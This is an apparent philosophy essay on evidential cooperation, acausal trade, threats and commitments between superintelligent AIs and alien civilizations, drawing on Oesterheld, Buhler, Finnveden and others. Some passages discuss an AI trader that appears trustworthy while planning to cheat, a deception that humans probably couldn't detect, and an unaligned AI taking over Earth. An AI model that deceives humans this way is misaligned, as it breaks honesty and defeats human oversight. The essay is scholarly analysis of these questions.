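One version of Newcomb's problem replaces the money with doses of a life-saving cure. The open box holds one dose. The closed box holds ten if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and none otherwise. According to evidential decision theory, taking only the closed box saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, while taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, which is 8.8 fewer. According to causal decision theory, taking both saves one more life than taking only the closed box.

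Suppose you give EDT a 1% chance of being right and weight each theory's stakes by its probability. Taking one box scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, and taking both scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large for the two options to tie. Suppose other agents face the same problem, and each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if you do. Each adds 1% of the original 8.8 lives to EDT's stakes, so the options tie with 1,025 other agents, and taking one box wins with more. CDT's stakes remain at one life, because you don't cause anything the others do.

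The numbers become more extreme in a large universe. In the earlier example with a billion weakly correlated agents, the suffering reducer lost 1 unit through her own action, but her cooperation was associated with a gain of 1,000,000 units and a total loss of 10,001. The stakes are therefore 1 unit under CDT and about 990,000 under EDT, so she should cooperate if her credence in EDT is above about 1 in 990,000. Treutlein suggests there may be a wager in favor of evidential cooperation at any nonzero credence in EDT.

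MacAskill and colleagues appeal to intuitions about stakes to argue for hedging between decision theories instead of following the one that seems most likely. If the open box contains a stick of gum and the closed one may contain a cure for a million people, most of us would leave the gum. If only the gum is at stake according to EDT, but a million lives are at stake according to CDT, most of us would take both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a book from the future that proves which theory is correct and costs $5 to read. Buying it seems sensible when lives are at stake, but it would be a waste of $5 according to either theory, since each already implies what you should do.

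They admit that hedging leads to a regress. To weigh two decision theories, you need a further theory about how to weigh them, and you should be uncertain about that one too. They leave open whether you should hedge, and argue only about what follows if you should.

Even if hedging is right in general, I doubt that it should extend to a one in 990,000 chance that EDT is true. At odds that long, cooperation resembles Pascal's mugging, since all the expected gains disappear together if EDT is false. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that EDT implies risk neutrality in moral decisions under plausible assumptions, but this doesn't resolve the problem, because someone who doubts EDT needn't accept risk neutrality on those grounds. The wager is more persuasive for someone who gives EDT a 10% or 30% chance, which seems reasonable given how divided philosophers are.

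The wager also doesn't change which act EDT favors. If an AI's choices were much better evidence about agents who share its values than about aliens who don't, EDT could favor keeping the star, and the wager would strengthen the case for doing so.

### Comparing the stakes, and infinite worlds

Comparing stakes requires a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues use the same values for both theories, arguing that EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good outcomes are. This seems right for a human-aligned AI, whose values come from humans whichever theory it follows.

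They answer the possible objection that EDT always wins with this scale by giving a case in which it doesn't. You face a Newcomb problem whose prizes go to charity, and your evil twin faces the same problem with prizes half as large. The twin chooses as you do and gives the money to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Adding the twin leaves CDT's stakes at $10,000 but lowers EDT's from $9,600 to $4,800.

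Among a vast number of agents, some will be good twins and others evil twins. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if the two groups balanced, so the stakes under EDT are almost certainly large in one direction or the other. But an agent has to act on the difference it expects, which may be zero if it has no idea which group is larger. It does have a little evidence that good twins are more common, because it knows that at least one agent, itself, combines its way of deciding with its values.

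Infinite universes raise a further problem. If infinitely many agents each save ten lives, the total is infinite, but it is also infinite if each saves one, so on ordinary arithmetic EDT would be indifferent. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule on which one act is better than another if its expected value is higher in every region centered on the agent beyond a certain size. Under this rule, EDT's stakes grow without limit as the region expands and CDT's don't, so the wager succeeds for any nonzero credence in EDT.

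The rule's verdict can depend on where people are, even when everyone's welfare stays the same. Suppose that some agents tend to do the opposite of what you do. Moving the people they save closer to you can reverse the verdict. We could avoid this by holding that location doesn't matter, but then, given some other plausible assumptions, many infinite worlds are incomparable. The stakes of the two theories may then be incomparable too. MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager. Infinite worlds are a problem for nearly every theory that adds up value, but they are harder to ignore when an argument relies on the universe being large.

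### What functional and updateless theories need

A distant agent's choice matters to an FDT agent only if both agents' choices depend logically on the same decision function, as two calculators' answers depend on the same arithmetic. Evidence alone isn't enough, so FDT agents can chew gum and also smoke in Neal's example. But this requirement may exclude many aliens whose choices are evidence about ours for other reasons, such as a tendency that evolution produces in most intelligent species. FDT also lacks an agreed formal definition, and it's unclear how it applies to agents whose reasoning is similar but not identical to ours.

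In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes a related theory that covers some agents who aren't identical. He uses the word "linking" for a restriction on which choices two agents can jointly make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, if both players in a prisoner's dilemma believe that they will choose alike, each cooperates and the belief is true. If both believe that they will choose differently, each defects, so they choose alike and the belief is false. Armstrong's agents accept a self-confirming linking with anyone who would accept it too.

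CDT fits this pattern too, since the belief that others choose independently is self-confirming. A universe of causal theorists and a universe of Armstrong's agents could each have true beliefs about how their members' choices are related, though the second would be richer. Armstrong notes that his theory still needs an agreed way to divide the gains. It works with infinitely many agents if their utilities are bounded or they have finitely many options. But he leaves aside linkings that are likely but not certain, which the argument about a billion agents with a 1% correlation depends on. EDT handles that argument easily, while neither FDT nor Armstrong's theory yet has a worked-out way to do so.

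Updateless agents also need a logical or evidential link between their policies and those of others. A CDT agent could get something similar by committing in advance. Oesterheld imagines one that learns it will be copied tonight and that the copies will play the donation game tomorrow. It should commit today to cooperating, because its copies will inherit the commitment. This reasoning doesn't extend to aliens in general, since they aren't copies of any future version of the AI.

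### Correlations in the mind of the reasoner

For an EDT agent, a correlation with another agent consists of two conditional probabilities: how likely the other agent is to cooperate if the EDT agent cooperates, and how likely if the EDT agent defects. The EDT agent will either cooperate or defect, so it can never check both probabilities. This makes it hard to say what it would mean for them to be correct.

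Suppose two superintelligences, Alice and Bob, can read each other's programs but can't run them in full, since each program includes a prediction of the other. Alice considers committing to cooperate. Using her methods for reasoning about programs, she predicts that Bob would respond by defecting, so she doesn't commit. Bob, using his own methods, predicts that he would have cooperated. They miss a deal both wanted, and neither discovers an error, because Alice never made the commitment.

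Failed predictions expose mistaken beliefs about physics and mathematics, but they are much less likely to expose mistaken beliefs about choices that nobody makes. Two equally capable minds could therefore agree about every testable fact and still disagree about how strongly their choices are correlated.

Neal gives a simple model in which the strength of the correlation depends on what one believed beforehand. Alice thinks that she and Sue are typical members of a population, but doesn't know what share of it cooperates. Suppose her initial beliefs are equivalent to having seen n people make the choice, half of whom cooperated. Then her own cooperation raises the probability that Sue cooperates, compared with her own defection, by

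c = 1/(n + 1)

If n is 2, c is 1/3, but if n is 1,000, c is only about 0.001. Two agents who have never observed an alien could start from these different positions, and neither could show the other to be wrong.

Some correlations, such as the one between exact copies, are hard to dispute, and minds that are good at prediction may converge on similar methods for judging the rest. Agents could also test correlations by occasionally making a choice they expect to go badly and observing the results, but an AI will never see how a civilization a hundred billion light years away responded. It should therefore allow for the possibility that aliens with the same evidence see no correlation and keep their resources for themselves. This possibility makes precise estimates of c hard to take seriously, though it doesn't make cooperation irrational for an EDT agent.

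### Knowing too much

In Neal's model, c shrinks as Alice learns more about how others choose. If she knew the exact share of cooperators, and knew nothing that distinguished Sue from the others, she would learn nothing about Sue from her own choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. When an agent can already see the million, its choice gives it no evidence about whether the money is there, so EDT gives it no reason to leave the $1,000.

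A very large number of partners can make up for a lot of knowledge, but not for unlimited knowledge. Take the suffering reducer's billion agents and 1,000 value systems again, and suppose for simplicity that Neal's formula applies to all of them:

| Comparable choices already known | Approximate c | Gain for her aim | Loss to her aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 100 units | 2 units |
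| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1 units | 1 unit |

She should cooperate in the first case but not in the second. With infinitely many partners, there might be no such threshold. But if she knew the exact share of cooperators, c would be zero and no number of partners would help.

An AI running a galaxy might know much more than humans do about what alien civilizations decide. It couldn't observe the aliens, but it could simulate the evolution of many civilizations and see what they conclude about decision theory. The better it got at this, the less it would learn about the aliens' decisions from its own choice.

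It might also know too much about itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if an agent is certain it won't take an action, probabilities conditional on that action are undefined, so the agent can't use EDT to evaluate it. Making the agent artificially uncertain about its own behavior is one way around this, but the paper describes it as unsatisfactory.

Updatelessness is meant to solve the problem of knowing too much about others. In Oesterheld's original version of the postal worker story, the worker predicts that most of the other players will defect. All the players hear similar predictions while they can still change their replies, which leads them to defect. If they had all committed to cooperating whatever they heard, most of the predictions would have been of cooperation. Oesterheld argues that agents who accept non-causal reasoning should make the same kind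 of commitment about everything they might learn in future. An AI that did so could study aliens as closely as it liked without losing its reason to cooperate.

The AI has to make the commitment before it learns much about alien civilizations, though. An AI that already knew a great deal about them when it first considered the question would have to rely on arguments for honoring commitments that one would have made but didn't. Oesterheld mentions such arguments and describes them as more complicated and less well established.

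An updateless AI could also give up a lot for little in return. Suppose the AI learned that hardly any civilization gives weight to human values. An EDT agent would keep the star. An updateless agent might still devote it to the music, because that was the best policy before it found out. Whether an AI serving humans should do this depends partly on whether those humans would want to honor a bargain they would have made beforehand, even after learning that they will get almost nothing from it.

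## Whether our choices tell us anything about agents with other values

Suppose the AI follows EDT and knows little enough about aliens that its own choice can still be evidence about what they do. It still matters which distant agents its choice is evidence about. Agents who share human values already use their resources as humans would want. If the AI's choice is evidence only about them, then giving the music a star is evidence that they are giving stars away too, but not that anyone else is helping humans. Under EDT, the AI should then keep the star. Treutlein gets the same result in his model, where an agent who is certain that everyone else shares its values gains nothing from trade.

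The argument works only if some agents decide as the AI does but have different values. The AI's choice must also be reasonably good evidence about what those agents choose, compared with the evidence it gives about agents who share its values. Oesterheld thinks both conditions probably hold, but some writers who accept his decision theory doubt it.

### Thinking alike and wanting different things

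Oesterheld's argument relies on the claim that a decision theory doesn't determine its user's goals, so values and ways of deciding can vary independently. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, defended by Bostrom and others, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. Someone could devise a decision theory with morality built in, which would forbid Oesterheld's twenty sadists from torturing anyone, and some people might call it the correct theory. But a sadist could torture more by following an ordinary theory, so agents with all sorts of goals would still favor ordinary theories.

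He also gives an example from Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter in decisions but have very different values.

Two people on one planet are weak evidence about the universe, and the rest of the argument shows only what is possible. A mind can combine EDT with a love of music or paperclips, but that doesn't tell us how often evolution produces each combination. Oesterheld concedes that values and ways of deciding may go together in practice. He thinks it very unlikely that they do so strongly enough to make much difference, but he lists as an open question whether cooperators would form clusters of highly correlated agents. Such clusters would matter most if the members of each one shared the same values.

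### Near-copies and contrarians

Someone might think their choices are evidence only about near-copies of themselves. Near-copies mostly want the same things, so they have little to trade. At most they might need to coordinate. For example, if they all want a certain theorem proved once, somewhere in the universe, they shouldn't all spend their lives on it.

Oesterheld doubts this view, but only tentatively, because there is no agreed formal theory of such matters. He points out that agents can follow EDT with any values and with different ways of estimating conditional probabilities. This seems right, but following the same theory isn't enough to make two agents choose alike. The superintelligences Alice and Bob missed a deal they both wanted because they estimated the relevant probabilities differently.

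A stranger worry is that some agents tend to do the opposite of what we do, so that our cooperating would be evidence that they defect. Oesterheld asks us to suppose we estimate that 0.1% of evolved agents who have thought about the argument cooperate. If we then learned that one of them, picked at random, had cooperated, we would raise our estimate a little, whereas negative correlation would require us to lower it. A few agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but there is no obvious reason why evolution would produce many of them.

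An agent can't make everyone else cooperate by deliberately turning itself into a contrarian and then defecting. Oesterheld compares the attempt to committing to state the hundredth digit of pi and then saying "6" in the hope of making the digit 6. A real contrarian has to cooperate whenever the others defect, so it isn't free to choose defection and let the others adjust. If the agent wasn't correlated with anyone beforehand, it could defect without becoming a contrarian. If it was positively correlated with others, its decision to become a contrarian is evidence that they are doing the same.

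There is also a mathematical limit on how much negative correlation a group can contain. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match. To generalize this, write 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The covariance of two agents' choices measures how far they move together, and with these numbers it lies between −1/4 and 1/4. The variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative. It equals the sum of the n agents' individual variances, each at most 1/4, plus n(n − 1) times the average covariance between pairs. Therefore

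average covariance ≥ −1/(4(n − 1))

With a billion agents, a typical agent's covariances with all the others can't add up to less than −1/4, but they could add up to nearly 250 million. Oesterheld tentatively concludes that unless we have reason to think we are unusual, we should act as if correlations are mostly positive, because our choices could matter enormously if they are and hardly at all if they are mostly negative. He adds that the details, and even whether the argument works, depend on how likely we think each pattern of correlation is.

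However, the limit applies to the average over all pairs, which can conceal the most damaging pattern. Suppose that half of all agents want music, half want what humans want, and everyone chooses the same as their own half and the opposite of the other. Each agent's covariances with its own half almost cancel its covariances with the other half, and the total is exactly −1/4, which the limit permits. Yet an agent's cooperation would then be a sure sign that everyone with the other values was defecting. It is hard to think of anything that would produce this pattern, and with many value systems it can't be nearly so extreme. If there were 1,000 equally large groups, each perfectly correlated within itself, the average correlation between groups couldn't be lower than −1/999. Still, the limit doesn't determine how the evidence from our choices divides between agents who share our values and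 agents who don't.

### Alice before lunch

Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, accepts that evidential cooperation is rational in theory but doubts that it should change what anyone does. He imagines Alice, who plans to spend her career reducing the risk of suffering on a vast scale. After hearing the argument, she wonders whether to work instead for a compromise between her values and those of distant agents. Buhler says this should change her plans only if her choices are linked to those of agents with different values, if she can find out what those values are and how common each is, and if she can work out what to do about it. He mainly disputes the second condition.

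Buhler begins with the conditions for two agents' decisions to be linked. The agents need compatible decision theories, though he thinks earlier writers were wrong to treat this as nearly sufficient. They must also process information so similarly that the same inputs would lead them to the same beliefs about whether they are linked, and they must actually have received sufficiently similar evidence.

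Buhler regards this combination as extremely contrived, at least for humans. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood, who presented it or their tone of voice. Buhler says that if he faced a one-shot prisoner's dilemma on an ambitious day, he would list the conditions for being linked to the other player, estimate how likely they were to hold and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day, he would assume there was no link and defect. So even a slightly different version of him might not be linked to him.

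Buhler compares two prisoner's dilemmas. In one, Alice after lunch plays against herself before lunch. In the other, she plays against a randomly chosen cooperator from elsewhere in the universe. He expects us to bet that her decision is linked to that of her earlier self. He infers that when two agents' decisions are linked, it is usually because they share experiences, genes or a mental architecture. Similarly, two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related, because evolution seldom produces such a close match from separate origins. Experiences and genes also strongly influence values, so the agents linked to Alice will mostly want what she wants.

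Some of them might still have other values. Buhler argues that these agents must have become linked with Alice in one of a few specific ways, so she has no reason to expect their values to be typical of cooperators in general. To discover those values, she would need simulations detailed enough to track tiny influences on how each agent developed, which would probably take more resources than she could gain. If she relied on rough guesses instead, she would more likely waste effort than benefit. He concludes that she should carry on as before.

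Buhler wrote this in June 2023. When he published it, he warned that his thinking had changed since then and that the text might not reflect his current views.

The comparison with lunch proves less than he needs. For simplicity, he assumes two agents are either linked or not. If links come in degrees, the example shows only that Alice's choice is better evidence about her earlier self than about a stranger, which nobody disputes. Her choice could still be weak evidence about strangers, and there are far more of them. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden says his own choices are the strongest evidence about people in exactly his position, but he expects most of his influence to come from weaker evidence about a much larger number of agents. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* also accepts that the link weakens as agents become more different, and relies on there being extremely many agents.

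The analogy with animals also has a problem. Related animals are common because they inherit features from shared ancestors. Civilizations that have never been in contact have no shared ancestors, so an agent in another civilization could closely match Alice only by chance. Such matches are extraordinarily rare if Tegmark's estimate of the distance to the nearest exact copy is even roughly right. Agents who independently arrive at the same abstract argument about cooperation may also be rare, but they don't have to match Alice in nearly as many ways.

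Buhler could reply that he means similar kinds of history rather than literal descent. Perhaps social animals that raise their young for many years tend to develop both our style of reasoning and our values. This version is harder to dismiss because it allows for a huge number of agents who resemble us in both respects.

The fragility of links wouldn't matter much by itself. If Alice's mood can break the link between her choice and the one she would make on another day, it weakens her evidence about agents who share her values as well as about those who don't. As in the suffering reducer's case, only a large difference in the strength of her evidence about the two groups would rule out cooperation.

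The link between agents' choices may also be stronger when the choice is more abstract. Two versions of Alice could disagree about how to help distant agents and still agree that they should try. A summary of *ECL potential objections and FAQ* responds to doubts about what cooperators should do by noting that commitments to benefit others have broad appeal. That appeal would help agents decide to cooperate, but they would still have to find out what the others want.

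DiGiovanni is similarly sceptical that evidential cooperation should guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Buhler considers DiGiovanni's version of the case better than his own, and DiGiovanni later wrote that he thought his version basically held up. Buhler's examples of fragility mostly concern humans, so they give us little reason to extend his conclusion to superintelligences. An AI running a galaxy presumably wouldn't change its mind about decision theory according to its mood or the time of day.

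### How much less evidence is too little

Let r be the strength of the evidence a choice gives about an agent with other values, divided by the strength of the evidence it gives about an agent with the same values. Oesterheld's calculations that assume equal correlations set r to 1. DiGiovanni thinks r is plausibly much lower, and on a strong reading of Buhler, r is close to zero.

In the earlier example, the suffering reducer has a billion correlated agents, 1,000 value systems and a 1% correlation with those who share her aim. If r is 1, her cooperation is associated with a gain of 1,000,000 units for her aim and a loss of 10,001. If r is 1/10, the gain is 100,000 and the loss is unchanged, so she should still cooperate. If r is 1/100, the gain is 10,000, just less than the loss. Buhler suggests that an enormous number of linked agents might make up for a tiny proportion with different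 values. But in a universe a thousand times larger, the agents who share her values would also be a thousand times more numerous, so the loss would grow in about the same proportion as the gain. Adding agents increases the net gain when cooperation is already worthwhile, but it can't make cooperation worthwhile when the loss clearly exceeds the gain.

Finnveden is one of the few people to give a numerical estimate of r. He considers two groups of humans who care about the distant future, one focused on creating as much good as possible and the other on preventing suffering. He asks how much evidence a choice by a member of one group provides about the choices of distant members of the other.

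The argument for cooperating is nearly the same whichever group you belong to, which suggests that your choice is equally good evidence about both. But we learn how people in general respond to the argument mostly by watching what they do, so your own choice may mainly add evidence about people who are especially similar to you, and shared values may be part of that similarity. Finnveden is quite uncertain, but averaging over the possibilities, he puts r at 10% or more, which would mean caring at least 10% as much about the other group's values as about his own.

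Finnveden's judgment here is about humans, and he has some evidence for it, since members of both groups have thought about cooperation in similar ways. We have no such evidence about aliens. He expects a weaker correlation with them, and says he would be surprised if the argument supported giving random alien values more than half the weight of our own. So the 10% figure isn't a lower limit for the civilization that wants music.

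The suffering reducer can afford a low r because her bargain is so favorable, at 100 units given for each unit lost. In Treutlein's model, where returns grow with the square root of spending, the gains are more sensitive. He finds that with two value systems they fall roughly with the square of an agent's belief that others have different values, and he argues that doubts about whether those others are similar enough to cooperate can go into the same number. If K value systems are equally common and equally well supplied, the best arrangement that treats them all alike multiplies what each one gets by

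√(1 + (K − 1) × r²)

Putting in some values of r gives these gains:

| r | Gain with 2 value systems | Gain with 1,000 value systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | about 3,060% |
| 1/10 | 0.5% | about 230% |
| 1/100 | 0.005% | about 5% |

With two value systems and r at 1/10, each agent should spend only 1% of its resources on the other's aim. So giving someone's values a tenth of the weight of your own can mean giving them much less than a tenth of your resources. With 1,000 value systems and the same r, each agent should give away about 91%, because square-root returns make the first resources spent on each new aim extremely productive.

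The right-hand column assumes that the AI knows what a thousand different kinds of agent want, which Buhler says Alice can't find out. If she guessed badly, most of those gains would disappear. They would also shrink if few aims offered such high returns at the start. Treutlein finds a gentler decline when returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources adds the same amount. A modest r then reduces the gains less, even with only two value systems.

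An agent needs less knowledge if it focuses on things that many value systems share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes someone moving a dollar from something only they value to something that all correlated agents value. If the others do the same, the person gives up a little of their private aim and gets a large increase in the shared one. This still requires the choices of agents with different values to be correlated, since otherwise only people who share the private aim would move their dollars.

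### A wager on r

If we don't know r, perhaps we should act as though it is high, because cooperation achieves the most when it is. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) offers several arguments of this kind for letting superrationality guide our actions. Buhler cites the post as a possible reason to assume that some linked agents have other values, but mentions that Lukas Gloor has raised objections that seem compelling.

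We can use the suffering reducer's numbers to show how such a wager could work. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that r is 1 and a 90% chance that it is 0, and her correlation with agents who share her aim is 1% either way. The expected gain from cooperating is 100,000 units and the loss is 10,001, so she should cooperate even though she thinks it will probably do nothing for her aim.

But the wager depends on assuming that only the correlation with other value systems is uncertain. Suppose instead that, in the 90% case, everyone who shares her aim does exactly what she does. Her cooperation would then set her aim back by about a million units in that case, or 900,000 in expectation, far more than the expected gain. A small chance of a very strong correlation can decide the result, but that correlation may be with agents who share her values. Since the agents most similar to her are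 also the most likely to be extremely correlated with her, the wager may well favor her own values.

Finnveden's 10% is already an average over his uncertainty, so it includes the chance that r is high. Adding a wager on top of his figure would count that chance twice.

### AIs built by different species

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes non-causal decision theory seriously, warned in 2021 against acting on such reasoning too early. He suspects, in a passage that Buhler quotes, that efforts to influence the wider universe based on our current understanding "will end up looking very misguided in hindsight", even if the decision theory behind them is right. He borrows Bostrom's image of a ladder on which each further step of reasoning reverses the previous conclusion, and thinks we are still on a low rung.

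The warning is more serious for Alice than for an AI that has a galaxy and millions of years to think. Finnveden also expects future decision-makers to be better placed than we are, because they will know far more about what other civilizations value and will decide directly what to do with the resources. This doesn't show that their choices will be linked to those of agents with other values, but there are some reasons to think AIs would be more correlated with one another than the species that built them are.

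One is that they would face more similar decisions. Finnveden thinks humans are probably more correlated with evolved aliens than with misaligned AIs (those whose values are very different from what their makers intended), because evolved aliens' minds and situations are more like ours. By the same reasoning, a human-aligned AI dividing up a galaxy may have more in common with an alien AI dividing up another than Alice has with an alien choosing a career.

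An AI's way of reasoning and its values can come from different sources, whereas Buhler's argument assumes that the same genes and experiences shape both. Engineers on two planets might separately find similar methods for building a good reasoner, because those methods work, and then give their AIs the different values of their own species. If so, r could be much higher for the AIs than for their makers.

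It might not turn out that way. An AI that serves humans may take its views on decision theory from them, which Treutlein thinks could be important if the gains from cooperation are large. Its choice about the music would then partly reflect human philosophy, and how well it matched alien AIs' choices would depend on whether aliens had reached similar views. Some builders might also follow Finnveden's suggestion of keeping early AIs away from the topic until everyone understands it better, and the choices of an AI that has never considered the argument are no evidence about the choices of AIs that have. Today's AIs also aren't obviously more consistent than Alice, since Claude Haiku 4.5 both cooperated and defected at the same stated similarity.

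## Trade between agents that predict one another, and the norms it might produce

Even if the AI's choice is poor evidence about what agents with other values choose, it could still affect what they do, because they might predict it. An alien superintelligence could work out what kind of AI humans would build and how that AI would treat the music, and then help humans only if it expects help in return. In this kind of exchange, called acausal trade, the traders don't have to reason alike, so a low r matters much less than in evidential cooperation. But each has to predict the other well, and being predictable also makes an agent easier to threaten.

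### How a trade without contact would work

According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Acausal trade*, the traders can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Each cooperates because it knows the other can predict its behavior very well, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem can.

Suppose the civilization that wants music has an AI of its own. To trade with it, the human-aligned AI would go through four steps:

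1. It infers that such a civilization probably exists, and what it wants.
2. It predicts the music AI's policy, meaning what the music AI would do if it expected help and what it would do if it didn't.
3. It checks that the policy is conditional, so that the music AI will help humans only if it predicts help for the music.
4. If so, and if the expected help is worth more than the stars it would give up, it helps.

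The music AI goes through the same steps. Suppose each AI has some spare stars, which are worth 1 unit to it if it uses them for its own aims and 10 units to the other AI if it uses them for that AI's aims. The table shows the results when all predictions are correct, with the payoff for human values first and the payoff for music second.

| | Music AI never helps | Music AI always helps | Music AI helps only if it predicts help |
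|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-aligned AI never helps** | 1, 1 | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Human-aligned AI always helps** | 0, 11 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| **Human-aligned AI helps only if it predicts help** | 1, 1 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

Without the last row and column, this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Against a conditional partner, though, the human-aligned AI gets 10 if it helps and 1 if it keeps its stars, so it can't get 11 by keeping them. A causal decision theorist would still keep them.

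The predictions don't have to be perfect. If the music AI is conditional and predicts correctly with probability p, helping is worth 10p and keeping the stars is worth 1 + 10(1 − p), so helping is better when p is above 0.55. The human-aligned AI may also doubt that its partner trades at all. Let f be the probability that the music AI is a conditional helper, and suppose that otherwise it never helps. Helping is then better when

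10f × (2p − 1) > 1

With p at 0.9, f has to be above 1/8.

One reason f could be low is that agents with acausal decision theories needn't be the ones that acquire the most resources, as DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. An agent can gain by keeping its promises when others see it make them and respond. That doesn't mean it will give up resources to honor a commitment that has no causal effect on anyone, and competition may eliminate agents that do.

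### Predicting a predictor

Each AI's action depends on what the other will do. If each tried to predict the other by fully simulating it, each simulation would contain a simulation of the AI running it, and so on without end. Critch (2023) argues in *Acausal normalcy* that advanced civilizations would instead reason about each other with arguments or formal proofs, which take much less computation and can avoid the regress.

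*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows how this works for simple programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The programs can therefore prove "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove a statement of this form can also prove its second half. So each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

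*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs with limited computing power. In its example, two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, yet no program can defect against a FairBot and have the FairBot cooperate.

Seeing a simulation of their interaction does not always lead agents to cooperate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers a device that shows two agents a simulation of their own prisoner's dilemma before they play it. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, because the simulated agents are not shown a simulation, so an agent who sees one knows that its own choice is the real one. The paper then considers nested simulations, which can leave agents unsure whether they are real.

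In the FairBot results, each program can read the other's code. An AI trading with a distant civilization would have to infer the other AI's design from physics and from guesses about how aliens evolve. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that an agent's control over approximate models of itself should "drop off sharply as logical correlation decreases", so a rough idea of what superintelligences tend to do may not be enough for cooperation. A reviewer who posted under Critch's essay also doubts that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond FairBots. But the reviewer expects mathematicians to find some other justification for this kind of cooperation.

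### Where trade and evidential cooperation part ways

The more an AI knows about what aliens decide, the weaker its reason for evidential cooperation. Trade, however, requires the AI to know a lot about its partner's policy. If the AI learned that the music AI would help humans whatever anyone else did, it would have no reason to offer anything in return, but it could trade if it learned that the help depended on its own conduct. An AI that simulated thousands of civilizations might therefore lose most of its evidential reasons to cooperate while identifying civilizations it could trade with.

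A trader is also much more selective than Oesterheld's cooperators, who don't worry about free riders and help civilizations that can't help them back. A trader has no reason to help anyone who would help it regardless. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. It can tell them apart because it checks how its opponent would respond to a program that always defects. No program of the type the paper studies can cooperate with the first and defect against the second without a check involving some third program. If the music AI were like PrudentBot, a human-aligned AI known to help everyone would get 0 in the example and the music AI would get 11. So the human-aligned AI could lose some trades by being as generous as evidential cooperation recommends.

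Neither kind of cooperator can check afterwards whether the other side delivered. A trader therefore has a reason to be easy to understand, since its partner must be able to predict that it will deliver. But if it can fool its partner, it has an even stronger reason to look trustworthy while planning to cheat. A superintelligence may be able to detect this deception in another superintelligence, but humans probably couldn't.

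There is no sharp boundary between this kind of trade and evidential cooperation. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* asks how Critch's agreements by proof differ from evidential cooperation, which also requires no simulation. To an EDT agent, an accurate prediction is just a source of very strong correlation. The practical difference is that evidential cooperation usually relies on weak correlations with a vast number of unknown agents, while trade relies on a strong link to agents one understands.

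### Threats and early commitments

A conditional policy can also be hostile. Suppose the music AI will fill part of its territory with suffering unless the human-aligned AI devotes more stars to music. Giving in would make the outcome 5 units worse by human values. Carrying out the threat would make it 20 units worse by human values and 1 unit worse by the music AI's. The threat is worth making if the human-aligned AI would give in, but the music AI gains nothing by threatening an AI that it correctly predicts will refuse. An AI that predictably ignores threats can therefore avoid many of them.

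Some values are harder to threaten than others. A civilization that only wants as many staples as possible can lose no more than the staples others might have made for it. Human values are easier to threaten, because suffering anywhere is bad by those values.

The defense fails if the other side committed first. The music AI might bind itself to carry out its threats before considering how anyone will respond, hoping that others will see no point in resisting. If the human-aligned AI has bound itself to refuse, humans lose 20 units and the music loses 1, though both sides would have preferred almost any deal. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a strategy can be the best one given what an agent knew when it chose it and still turn out badly, so intelligence alone doesn't rule out such conflicts. An AI that commits too early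 risks locking in a bad policy, but if it waits, others may commit first.

*Embedded Agency* describes a subtler danger. If a powerful predictor can tell an agent what it predicts, there may be several predictions that would each come true once the agent heard it, and the predictor can steer the agent by picking the one it prefers. The agent's protection is that it chose how it would respond to each prediction. Evidential cooperators are less exposed to these dangers because they don't need to study what particular aliens would do to them if they refused.

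### Paying distant AIs for mercy

One long dispute about acausal trade is over whether it could save humanity if an unaligned AI takes over Earth. People in parts of reality where things went better might be able to offer the AI something in return for leaving humans alive.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a way to give an unaligned AI a reason to spare humans. If humans build an aligned superintelligence, they should use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these societies and leaves its people unharmed, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If it wants only paperclips, it loses one planet by sparing humans in the real world but gains ten by sparing them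 in a simulation. Let s be the probability it assigns to being in a simulation. It should spare humans if 10s > 1 − s, or s > 1/11.

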